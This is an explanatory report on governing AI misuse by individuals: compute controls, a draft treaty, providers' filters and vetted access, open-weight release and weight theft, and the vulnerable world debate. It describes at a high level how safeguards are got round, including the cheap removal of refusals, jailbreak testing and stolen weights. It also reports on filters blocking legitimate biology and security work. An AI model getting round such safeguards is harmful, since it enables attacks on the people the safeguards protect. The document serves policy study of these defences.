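The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The strictest option requires the chip to answer a signal from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a signal reaches the chip and back within 10 milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip sold to Malaysia but located in northern China could not answer a server in Malaysia quickly enough. Less demanding options include inspections and written assurances from the owner.

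The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that this version refers to "periodic" audits, and that an owner who knows when the inspectors will come can move the smuggled chips first. The requirement could also take a year to come into force. The bill's final text may differ.

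Industry's objections to chip tracking have weakened. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In December Nvidia announced that it would require foreign neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its software to track the location of processors.

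Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. Mechanisms built into the chip could do more, such as limiting how fast it exchanges data with other chips so that nobody can combine thousands of them for a large training run. Sastry and colleagues suggest that these mechanisms could also require a renewable licence, but warn that criminals could hijack a remote off switch to shut down computers that people depend on. In November 2025, researchers at the non-profit MIRI thought that reliable on-chip mechanisms would take another two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant recent progress.

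None of this applies to a person who runs a model on a home computer, but export controls may affect which models that person can get. If Chinese companies had fewer chips, their open-weight models might lag further behind. But the companies might also work harder on efficient methods, as DeepSeek did, and publish them. Sastry and colleagues add that denying chips to China gives it a stronger reason to build its own chip supply chain, which would eventually weaken the controls.

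### A treaty that monitors small clusters

The MIRI researchers were writing a draft treaty, which goes much further than any of these measures. Its purpose is to prevent the creation of superintelligence, which they believe could lead to human extinction, and they regard a reduction in misuse as a side benefit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

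- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, or further train an existing model with more than 10²³.
- Anyone who trains with more than 10²² FLOP must hand over the code and data for review beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

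These limits are low. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the amount at which the ban begins. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the sixteen-chip limit so that ordinary people would not break the rules by accident and developers would find it hard to combine many small clusters into a large one.

This is the only instrument that would apply to some lone individuals, because they can rent chips they could not afford to buy. The researchers estimate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. Renting them for that long would cost around $7,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Anyone doing this would need approval from two governments.

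People who only fine-tune or run a model would mostly be unaffected. Removing Llama 2's refusals takes $200, which would buy about 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP at the same price and Grok 4's training efficiency. That is a sixtieth of the amount at which monitoring starts. Scher and colleagues say it is not feasible to stop people from using weights that are already public. The treaty would make it harder to run the very largest models in private, since even a compressed Kimi K3 needs slightly more memory than the 1.28 terabytes allowed for an unmonitored cluster. But people could still run existing models on rented chips in monitored data centres, and smaller models at home.

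The treaty would affect lone individuals indirectly. If nobody could train a model above the limit, nobody could publish one, so downloadable models would not improve much further. Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control inference, which would take more invasive measures.

Better algorithms would undermine the limits, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one chip will do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and eventually a consumer computer will be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think that they should not. They propose prohibiting research on better training methods for general AI instead. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills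 for this research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering, and rewards or protection for whistleblowers.

This protects the privacy of millions of computer users but limits the freedom of a few thousand researchers. Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, and they defend these restrictions only because they consider the alternative worse. The restrictions would also have to work very well, because one person could publish an idea that makes the compute limits obsolete with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in a single step.

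No government has agreed to any of this. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will is missing and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as confidence-building and transparency measures between states.

### The price of a lower limit

A government could lower compute limits to cover smaller actors. The table shows the approximate cost of reaching various limits with rented chips, assuming $2.50 per chip-hour and the efficiency of Grok 4's training, which is somewhat lower than MIRI assumes.

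| Training compute | Approximate cost | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $125 million | A few frontier developers |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $12.5 million | Well-funded companies |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.25 million | Start-ups and large research groups |
| 10²² FLOP | $12,500 | Small laboratories and determined individuals |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | $125 | Students and hobbyists |

A training-compute limit low enough to cover a person who removes a model's refusals for $200 would also cover a student who fine-tunes a model on one rented chip over a long weekend. Nearly everyone it covered would be harmless, but the regulator would still have to process their reports. No training limit, however low, would cover someone who misuses a model without training it. Detecting that misuse would require monitoring inference, which for open-weight models means monitoring private computers.

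Such monitoring creates records of what people compute, which can reveal their health, politics or business plans. A central store of these records would attract spies and thieves. Sastry and colleagues also worry that officials could abuse the power to decide who may use computers, or that powerful companies could sway those decisions in their own favour. They would therefore control compute only where the harm would be too large to repair, and rely on penalties after the fact for other harms.

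A fixed compute threshold can also become intrusive over time. Heim and Koessler point out that chips get cheaper, so each year smaller organisations can reach it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a dangerous model will take less compute to train, but the growing number of harmless developers above it is a reason to raise it. A regulator focused on the frontier will raise the threshold over time and accept that it no longer covers capabilities that used to be at the frontier.

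### What supporters claim

Supporters of compute governance do not claim that it can police individuals. Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate the use of AI as well, and say that compute governance will work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are public. Heim and Koessler say that most legal requirements for AI should not depend on training compute. Liability and criminal law, for instance, should apply whether a person causes harm with a small model or a large one.

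Supporters of compute controls want oversight of frontier models and time to test them. As long as more compute produces better models, new capabilities will tend to appear first at a few companies that a government can identify. If companies must report training runs above a compute threshold, the government can learn about a model before its training is finished, and someone can test it while only one company has it. The results can then influence whether the company publishes the weights, which is the decision that matters most for misuse by a lone individual.

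How much time this gains depends on other developers. In 2026, open-weight models usually matched closed ones within four to seven months, so a government that oversaw only the leading companies would have about that long to prepare. Export controls might extend this period by slowing other developers, while distillation shortens it. If the leading company published its own weights immediately, the government would have no time to prepare. Sastry and colleagues would use the time to build defences on large clusters, which can be governed, before people with clusters too small to govern acquire the same capabilities.

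## Can anyone control how a finished model is used?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can control much of what people do with it, but it loses nearly all of that control once other people have the weights. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI used their control to keep their models' strongest hacking abilities from the general public. For models that anyone can download, researchers have looked for safeguards that still work after someone alters the model. These look promising against biological misuse, but not so far against hacking. Supporters of compute governance mostly leave the use of finished models to other rules.

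### Filters, records and bans

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can act at several points. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company trains its model to refuse harmful requests and uses separate AI systems, called classifiers, to look for signs of abuse. The company also searches past activity for offenders and disrupts what they are doing. If an account looks risky, the model refuses a wider range of requests from it, and monitoring covers more of that user's activity at once.

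Anthropic often responds more mildly with Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Its classifiers check every request, and when they flag one related to hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a less capable Claude Opus model usually answers instead. Anthropic tells the user about the switch.

False alarms are less of a problem when a filter screens requests than they would be if the provider had to identify dangerous people. If the filter wrongly stops a harmless request, the user gets a somewhat worse answer, and nobody has to investigate that person.

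Monitoring also requires records, which some of OpenAI's early business customers refused to let it keep. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, even when customers use them through another company's platform. It says it will use the data for safety and not to train new models. Customers complained, and Anthropic says a later version, Fable 5.1, partly addresses their objections.

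Banning an account does less to stop a lone attacker, who may be able to open another or use somebody else's. The activist who broke into at least 14 European organisations used stolen keys for a month. Providers have therefore reserved their strictest identity checks for the abilities that worry them most.

### Abilities for vetted users only

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 12 organisations, including Anthropic, that would use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

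Two months after the first restricted release, Anthropic offered similar abilities to the public with filters. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and differ mostly in the checks Anthropic runs around it. Anyone can use Fable 5, while vetted users get Mythos 5, which has the hacking safeguards lifted.

Since February 2026, OpenAI has made some hacking help depend on the user's identity. The reason given in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) is that a request often doesn't reveal its purpose. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may want to repair it or to attack the people who use it. A filter that checks only the wording can't tell these people apart, but a provider that knows who is asking has a better chance.

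OpenAI asks applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not pass their access to customers. OpenAI also verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal statements. Since September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device, so a stolen password is no longer enough to get in.

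OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access in the Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers that block ordinary defensive work. Daybreak Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including developing attacks to test a system.

OpenAI tested how much difference this made by sending its models requests for advanced hacking help. The standard version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the version for Blue members completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, for Red members, completed 95.0%. Blue members gained little on these requests because the model still refused, even without the classifiers. The test shows how differently OpenAI treats strangers and vetted users, but it didn't measure how often a determined stranger would eventually get help.

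OpenAI took stronger precautions with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to be rated "Critical" in computer security, the top rating for dangerous abilities in its internal safety framework. A model with this rating can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

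When OpenAI released Astra in September, the public version refused advanced hacking requests. OpenAI gave full access to a small group of testers responsible for critical infrastructure, including the US government. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security research, to some Daybreak Red customers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that, by default, requests through the company's software interface must come from approved networks.

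Each new group of approved users adds people who might misuse their access or lose control of it. But a provider that hosts its model can see what approved users do with it and withdraw their access at any time, neither of which it could do if it had sent them the weights. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

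### How well the filters work, and who pays for them

The best public measurements come from Anthropic's work on classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The system also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, a substantial expense for a company that serves millions of people.

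The later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) added only 3.5% as much compute as the previous generation did, because it works in two stages. A very simple detector checks every exchange, and a stronger classifier, made from one of Anthropic's smaller models, provides the second check. The system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000.

Testers looked for a single technique that would make the model answer every one of eight dangerous questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and found none. Preventing such a technique is easier than preventing every useful answer, but it matters for biological weapons because a novice would need reliable help with many steps.

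In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round the rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the refusals trained into the model; the classifiers and account monitoring would be additional safeguards. The UK government reports that its AI Security Institute (AISI) found some way round the safeguards of every system it tested, although finding a general method for a newer generation of models took hours instead of minutes.

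These results suggest that filters make misuse considerably harder for most people. How much they reduce crime is unknown, because no provider can count attackers who gave up or went elsewhere. Anthropic thinks that preventing every general way round its filters is probably impossible, and it wants any that remain to be slow and difficult enough to use that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

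This caution also blocks some legitimate work, and a wider filter blocks more of it. Anthropic sorts computer security requests into four categories. It blocks prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, and high-risk work that professional testers also do, such as developing attacks. It aims to allow most lower-risk work but still blocks a large fraction of it, to be surer of catching the high-risk requests. Benign work, such as repairing code, should pass, though the filter occasionally blocks it by mistake.

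At launch, these wide filters triggered in just under 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. This is not directly comparable with the 0.05% refusal rate, because a session can contain many requests and the Fable 5 filters are much broader. It does show that a rate measured on a narrow filter is a poor guide to how much a broad one will affect users.

Restrictions on use have hampered biologists most. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August the company rewrote the rules for its classifier, which cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its own testing. This made it easier to ask about symptoms or laboratory results, but Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

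Anthropic reasons that beneficial and harmful biology often involve the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The scientists who developed the blood pressure drug captopril began with toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocks help with dangerous substances will therefore also block some medical research. Anthropic is trying to solve this by vetting researchers, as it does with hacking.

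Security workers have similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading models often refused many defenders' requests. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks might interrupt work not obviously related to security, especially long tasks the model does by itself.

Vetting also introduces errors. According to the help page for OpenAI's Daybreak programme, people who fail verification can't retry or appeal, and support staff can't explain or change the result. Some individual members lost access because of a technical mistake in OpenAI's process. The company apologised and asked them to reapply, but didn't promise to approve them. A security researcher with no employer to speak for them may find this process harder than a large company does.

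### Why nobody can recall published weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, its filters, records and bans no longer apply to people who download the model. The filters are separate programs, so a person who runs the model at home can leave them out. Anyone with the weights can also cheaply remove the model's built-in refusals.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI switched users back to the earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. It could have published a better version, but the existing copies would still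 have worked.

Developers also have trouble learning what people do with those copies, because users alter them, rename them and pass them on, often across borders. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, first through accounts and only later as a download. The developer can then watch for unexpected uses while it can still decide against offering the download.

Cloud companies might take over some of the monitoring, since the largest open-weight models need rented chips. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider several ways of doing this in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, and Google is a large cloud provider. Software could scan some customers' activity for signs of misuse, or look for unusual patterns of compute use. They think these methods would work best together, so that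 a cloud company would inspect records only when a scan flagged possible misuse at the same time as compute use jumped.

They also list serious obstacles to monitoring. Contracts and privacy law restrict what a cloud company may look at, and customers who rent bare machines and install their own software are particularly hard to monitor. A search for security flaws might use no more compute than many ordinary jobs. Nobody has yet studied in depth whether monitoring would be practical, and even if it were, it wouldn't reach a model running on a home computer.

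### Making a model safer before release

Since the developer loses control at release, it has to do its safety work beforehand. It can test how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands, and it can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model.

OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models before publishing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles that required breaking into a practice system. They compared the altered models with other open-weight and closed models.

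The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger rating, the level under "Critical". Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have increased biological abilities slightly but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss.

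The design was sensible because OpenAI assumed that misusers would alter the model. The company also used some of the best training methods available, which few criminals could match. But it was judging its own product, and its researchers could test only methods they knew in 2025. People who downloaded the model can use tools and training methods invented since then, and OpenAI cannot withdraw the model if these make it more dangerous.

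In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, so that a model would have little dangerous knowledge to reveal even if someone removed its refusals. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and then tried to teach the filtered ones the missing material.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while safeguards added to an already trained model had generally failed within a few dozen steps. The researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, though it also removed many harmless documents. The main weakness was that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

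This weakness may help explain an apparently conflicting result. Casper and colleagues report that Wallace and colleagues found one version of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. The biology tests for gpt-oss included web browsing, which could supply some of the missing facts. Casper and colleagues suggest that whether filtering works may depend on its details, which developers often don't publish.

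Nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering. They may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained. A developer who finds at the end of a large training run that the filter missed too much may have to start again.

In October 2026 AISI published a test of filtering on open-weight protein models. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. This result is less encouraging than the one O'Brien and colleagues got with language models. Filtering therefore looks useful against someone with little skill, but less reliable against someone who can obtain the missing data and train a model on it.

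How well filtering works also seems to depend on the subject. According to Casper and colleagues, it works better for a whole field of science or engineering than for a narrow topic or for tendencies such as abusive language. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because the same knowledge helps people attack and repair software. A developer who removed it all would probably make the model worse at programming, one of the main things customers want. Filtering may therefore reduce the risk from biology, where the worst outcome would be most severe, but offers no clear way to reduce the computer crime that lone individuals already commit.

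### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids both the cost of training and the provider's filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share weights, and the classifiers that make Fable 5 safe enough to sell run separately on Anthropic's servers. A thief who copied the weights would get the model without those classifiers.

A person with few resources could get such a model in two ways. An employee or contractor might already have access to the files and could steal them with little money. Alternatively, a state or criminal group could do the difficult work of stealing the model, and the individual could then buy a copy or download a leaked one.

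The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat. At one gigabit per second, a thief would need about three hours to copy out the 1.4 terabytes of a compressed Kimi K3. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, copying would take 13 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use limits of this kind. They were among more than 100 security measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The measures were meant mainly to protect against skilled non-state groups, and Anthropic did not claim that they would stop the most sophisticated state attackers or insiders.

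OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation of the systems used to develop Astra and encryption of the model's checkpoints, which are saved copies of its weights. A stolen encrypted file is useless without the key, but the weights have to be readable while the model runs, so the company also has to protect the machines that run it. OpenAI monitors internal use of the model too, partly to detect harmful actions by the model itself.

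These commitments are hard to judge from outside because publishing a company's defences in detail would help attackers. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, proposed a common scale for these defences in 2024. Its five levels run from protection against amateurs to protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with criminal syndicates and insiders at the middle level. A laboratory at the middle level would be reasonably well defended against a lone thief but might still lose the model to a state. If that state published the weights or let them leak, a lone individual could get them too.

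### Whether to restrict open release

One of the main arguments for open release is that it helps research. Outsiders can study the internal workings of an open-weight model, alter it and repeat one another's experiments. With a hosted model, they can do only what the provider allows. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a near-frontier model. Their own proposals for safer release also need models that researchers can try to tamper with.

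Another argument for open weights is that if the best models exist only on a few companies' servers, those companies decide who may use them and for what. Through Daybreak, OpenAI has given its security models to NATO, the European Union's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. An agency in a country without good relations with the United States may have a harder time getting them. Open weights let such agencies, small companies and people with confidential data work without a provider's permission. They also put some competitive pressure on the providers.

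Supporters of openness add that one more release usually changes little, because an attacker who can already download a good model gains little from another of about the same quality. OpenAI made this argument for gpt-oss. It is a fair way to judge a single release, but every developer can use it, and each release raises the baseline for judging the next. If ten releases in a row were each 10% more capable than the last, the final model would be about 2.6 times as capable as the model before the first of them, although no single release had seemed important.

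Opponents of open release stress that a developer can't take back a published model, whereas it can still publish one it has withheld. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The best open models now trail the best hosted ones by roughly four to seven months, which leaves little time to discover what a new ability can do before anyone can download a model that has it.

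A rough formula can help decide when waiting to publish is worth the cost:

expected harm avoided = chance the model is dangerous × chance that testing reveals it × share of the harm that other models would not have made possible anyway × size of the harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and that three months of testing have a 50% chance of revealing the danger. If the model is dangerous, it would lead to $10 billion of harm, a quarter of which could not have happened with other models. Waiting for the tests would then avoid $62.5 million of expected harm, which would be worthwhile if the delay cost society less than that.

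Much of the disagreement is about the share of harm that other models would not have made possible. If an equally capable model is already available for download, this share is close to zero and a restriction achieves almost nothing. If the model has an ability that no open-weight model has, the share may be large. An engineered epidemic could also do so much harm that even a small chance of one would justify a long delay.

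This supports a narrow restriction better than a general one. A government could require independent testing before anyone publishes a model that is well ahead of existing open-weight models in a dangerous field. The testers would have to alter the model as an attacker would, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Most open models would not be affected, since they are not ahead in any dangerous field. A general ban on open weights would lose their benefits for research and competition, and people could often still cause the same harm with older models they had already downloaded.

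### What one country's rule would achieve

Even a narrow rule has limited reach if only one country adopts it. Many leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers such as Xiaomi, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). An American rule could keep OpenAI, Meta or xAI from publishing a dangerous model, but Moonshot could still release one with the same abilities, and someone in Ohio could download it to commit a crime.

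According to DIGIT, Anthropic said that other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the software flaws involved in the 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5. Users can also sometimes make up for a weaker model by paying for more inference. Goemans and colleagues cite a case in which DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

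Governments have some influence over a foreign developer, depending on how much business it does in their country. Xiaomi sells phones in Europe, so the European Union could threaten its business there. A company that earns little abroad and gives its model away has less to lose. A government could also order websites in its own country to remove the files, or forbid domestic companies from offering the model as a service. Many ordinary users would stop using the model because of the inconvenience. But someone planning a serious crime has already decided to break the law, and would only need to find one copy elsewhere.

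A rule in one country would still be useful if that country had the most capable models. If OpenAI published Astra's weights, anyone who rented enough chips would have its abilities immediately. Chinese developers could also build their next models on it. An American rule against such a release would preserve the months before developers elsewhere catch up. Filters against distillation serve the same purpose.

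The rule would become less useful as Chinese models got closer to the frontier. Even if it worked, it would push academics and small companies that need open weights to Chinese models, and American developers would have less influence over the safeguards in the models that most people download.

China also has reasons to restrict the most dangerous releases. Criminals can use a downloadable hacking model against Chinese hospitals and companies, and an epidemic could spread there from abroad. Z.ai temporarily withheld GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking abilities, so at least one Chinese developer accepts that some releases should be delayed. If the United States and China required similar tests before publication, the rules would cover most of the companies that can currently release a near-frontier model. Developers in countries such as France and South Korea could still publish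 theirs, and models already in circulation would remain available.

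## Can defences be ready before a dangerous capability spreads?

If governments can only delay the spread of a dangerous capability, the value of the delay depends on what people do in that time. In 2026 downloadable models have usually matched the best closed models' hacking abilities after four to seven months. That is enough time to patch a web browser and barely enough to patch a well-run company's servers. It is far too short to replace the old software in a power grid or to get a new vaccine to most people. Governments could complete checks on who buys synthetic DNA before models get much better at biology, but they have left gaps in those checks for years.

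### Easy nukes

The hardest case is a technology so destructive and easy to use that no delay is long enough. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

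In Bostrom's alternative history, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy method of making a nuclear bomb in 1933 and tries to keep it secret. To persuade colleagues not to publish related work, he has to tell them why, which spreads the secret. If a government closed every physics department, scientists abroad would still make the same discovery, and pieces of glass would remain everywhere even if it banned the material. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with abandoned cities, constant police raids and execution on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

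Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there may be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means at least the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

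The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime that nearly everyone condemns.
- Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".

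Bostrom thinks that halving the number of would-be attackers might cut the risk by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. One technology might let a person kill a million people and another a billion, and he treats each tenfold step as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents a catastrophe only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so halving removes about a tenth of the risk if the uncertainty covers three steps and about a twentieth if it covers six.

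Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need extremely effective preventive policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. If one attacker could start an epidemic that killed billions, every state would have to take part, so he also wants global governance strong enough to compel them. The system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might spread within days, so it might have to be built in advance and perhaps kept on standby.

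Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also leaves open whether the benefits of such surveillance would outweigh its dangers.

### Objections to watching everyone

Many critics object that the surveillance could itself be catastrophic. Bostrom concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone replace it. The forum post *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* rejects worldwide surveillance partly because it makes totalitarian lock-in, a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, more likely. If lock-in is about as bad as the devastation Bostrom fears, surveillance is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of devastation by more than it raises the risk of lock-in, but nobody has a good estimate of either effect.

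Hobson and Corry (2023) ask in *Existential security* who would act in humanity's name. They say the hypothesis leads to "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing", and warn that a global security elite could pursue the interests of powerful states while claiming to protect everyone.

Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, but the idea is worth taking seriously because the group is so small. If one person in a million wants to destroy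 civilisation, a repressive system that embitters one more in every million doubles the number. Ćirković would try to map possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones, and work against extremism.

*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient for preventing catastrophe. Vaccines or protective equipment might stop an engineered epidemic without it, and a state that can see everything might not use that power to protect anyone. Commenters reply that Bostrom is discussing technologies that devastate civilisation by default, so he assumes that ordinary protection fails. They are right about his definition, but it leaves open whether any real technology meets it.

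AI does not clearly meet it today, since making a pathogen still takes much more than a model can supply. Hacking is closer to the glass and battery because it needs only a computer and an internet connection, but known attacks by individuals have come nowhere near killing 15% of humanity.

How much harm one person can do also depends on how vulnerable the target is. Nielsen (2023) points out in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that whether a germ causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A society can therefore become less vulnerable to a technology without uninventing it or watching everyone who might use it.

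### Keeping the capability back or preparing for it

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) takes the first of these approaches to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think major powers can deter one another from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage those projects. Such threats would not deter terrorists, so the three also want to keep the most dangerous capabilities out of terrorists' reach. Governments would track high-end chips and stop smuggling. Developers and governments would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft, and AI companies would have incentives to detect and block malicious use.

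Hendrycks and colleagues would let a technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and the damage could be catastrophic. They regard the cases in between as debatable. They put biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure in the restricted group. A cure takes much longer to develop than an engineered virus takes to spread, and a power grid's operators have to protect every part of it, while an attacker needs only one way in.

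Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, replied in 2025 with *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts most of the reasons behind this strategy, agreeing that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that one success could be catastrophic. But she doubts that access controls can work for long, because the fixed level of capability they would have to restrict gets cheaper every year.

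She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium each year. At first, inspectors could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner would still control the frontier for other purposes, such as verifying agreements between the United States and China. For misuse, she recommends treating the period before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests two ways to lengthen it, which are to delay wide availability and to forecast dangerous capabilities earlier. In symbols:

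time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + lag before it is widely available

If a dangerous capability spreads six months after it first appears in a model, defenders have at most six months to prepare when nobody notices it before it appears. They have a year and a half if testers see it coming a year ahead.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar approach in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a capability that has spread to a given extent. They note that controlling the spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

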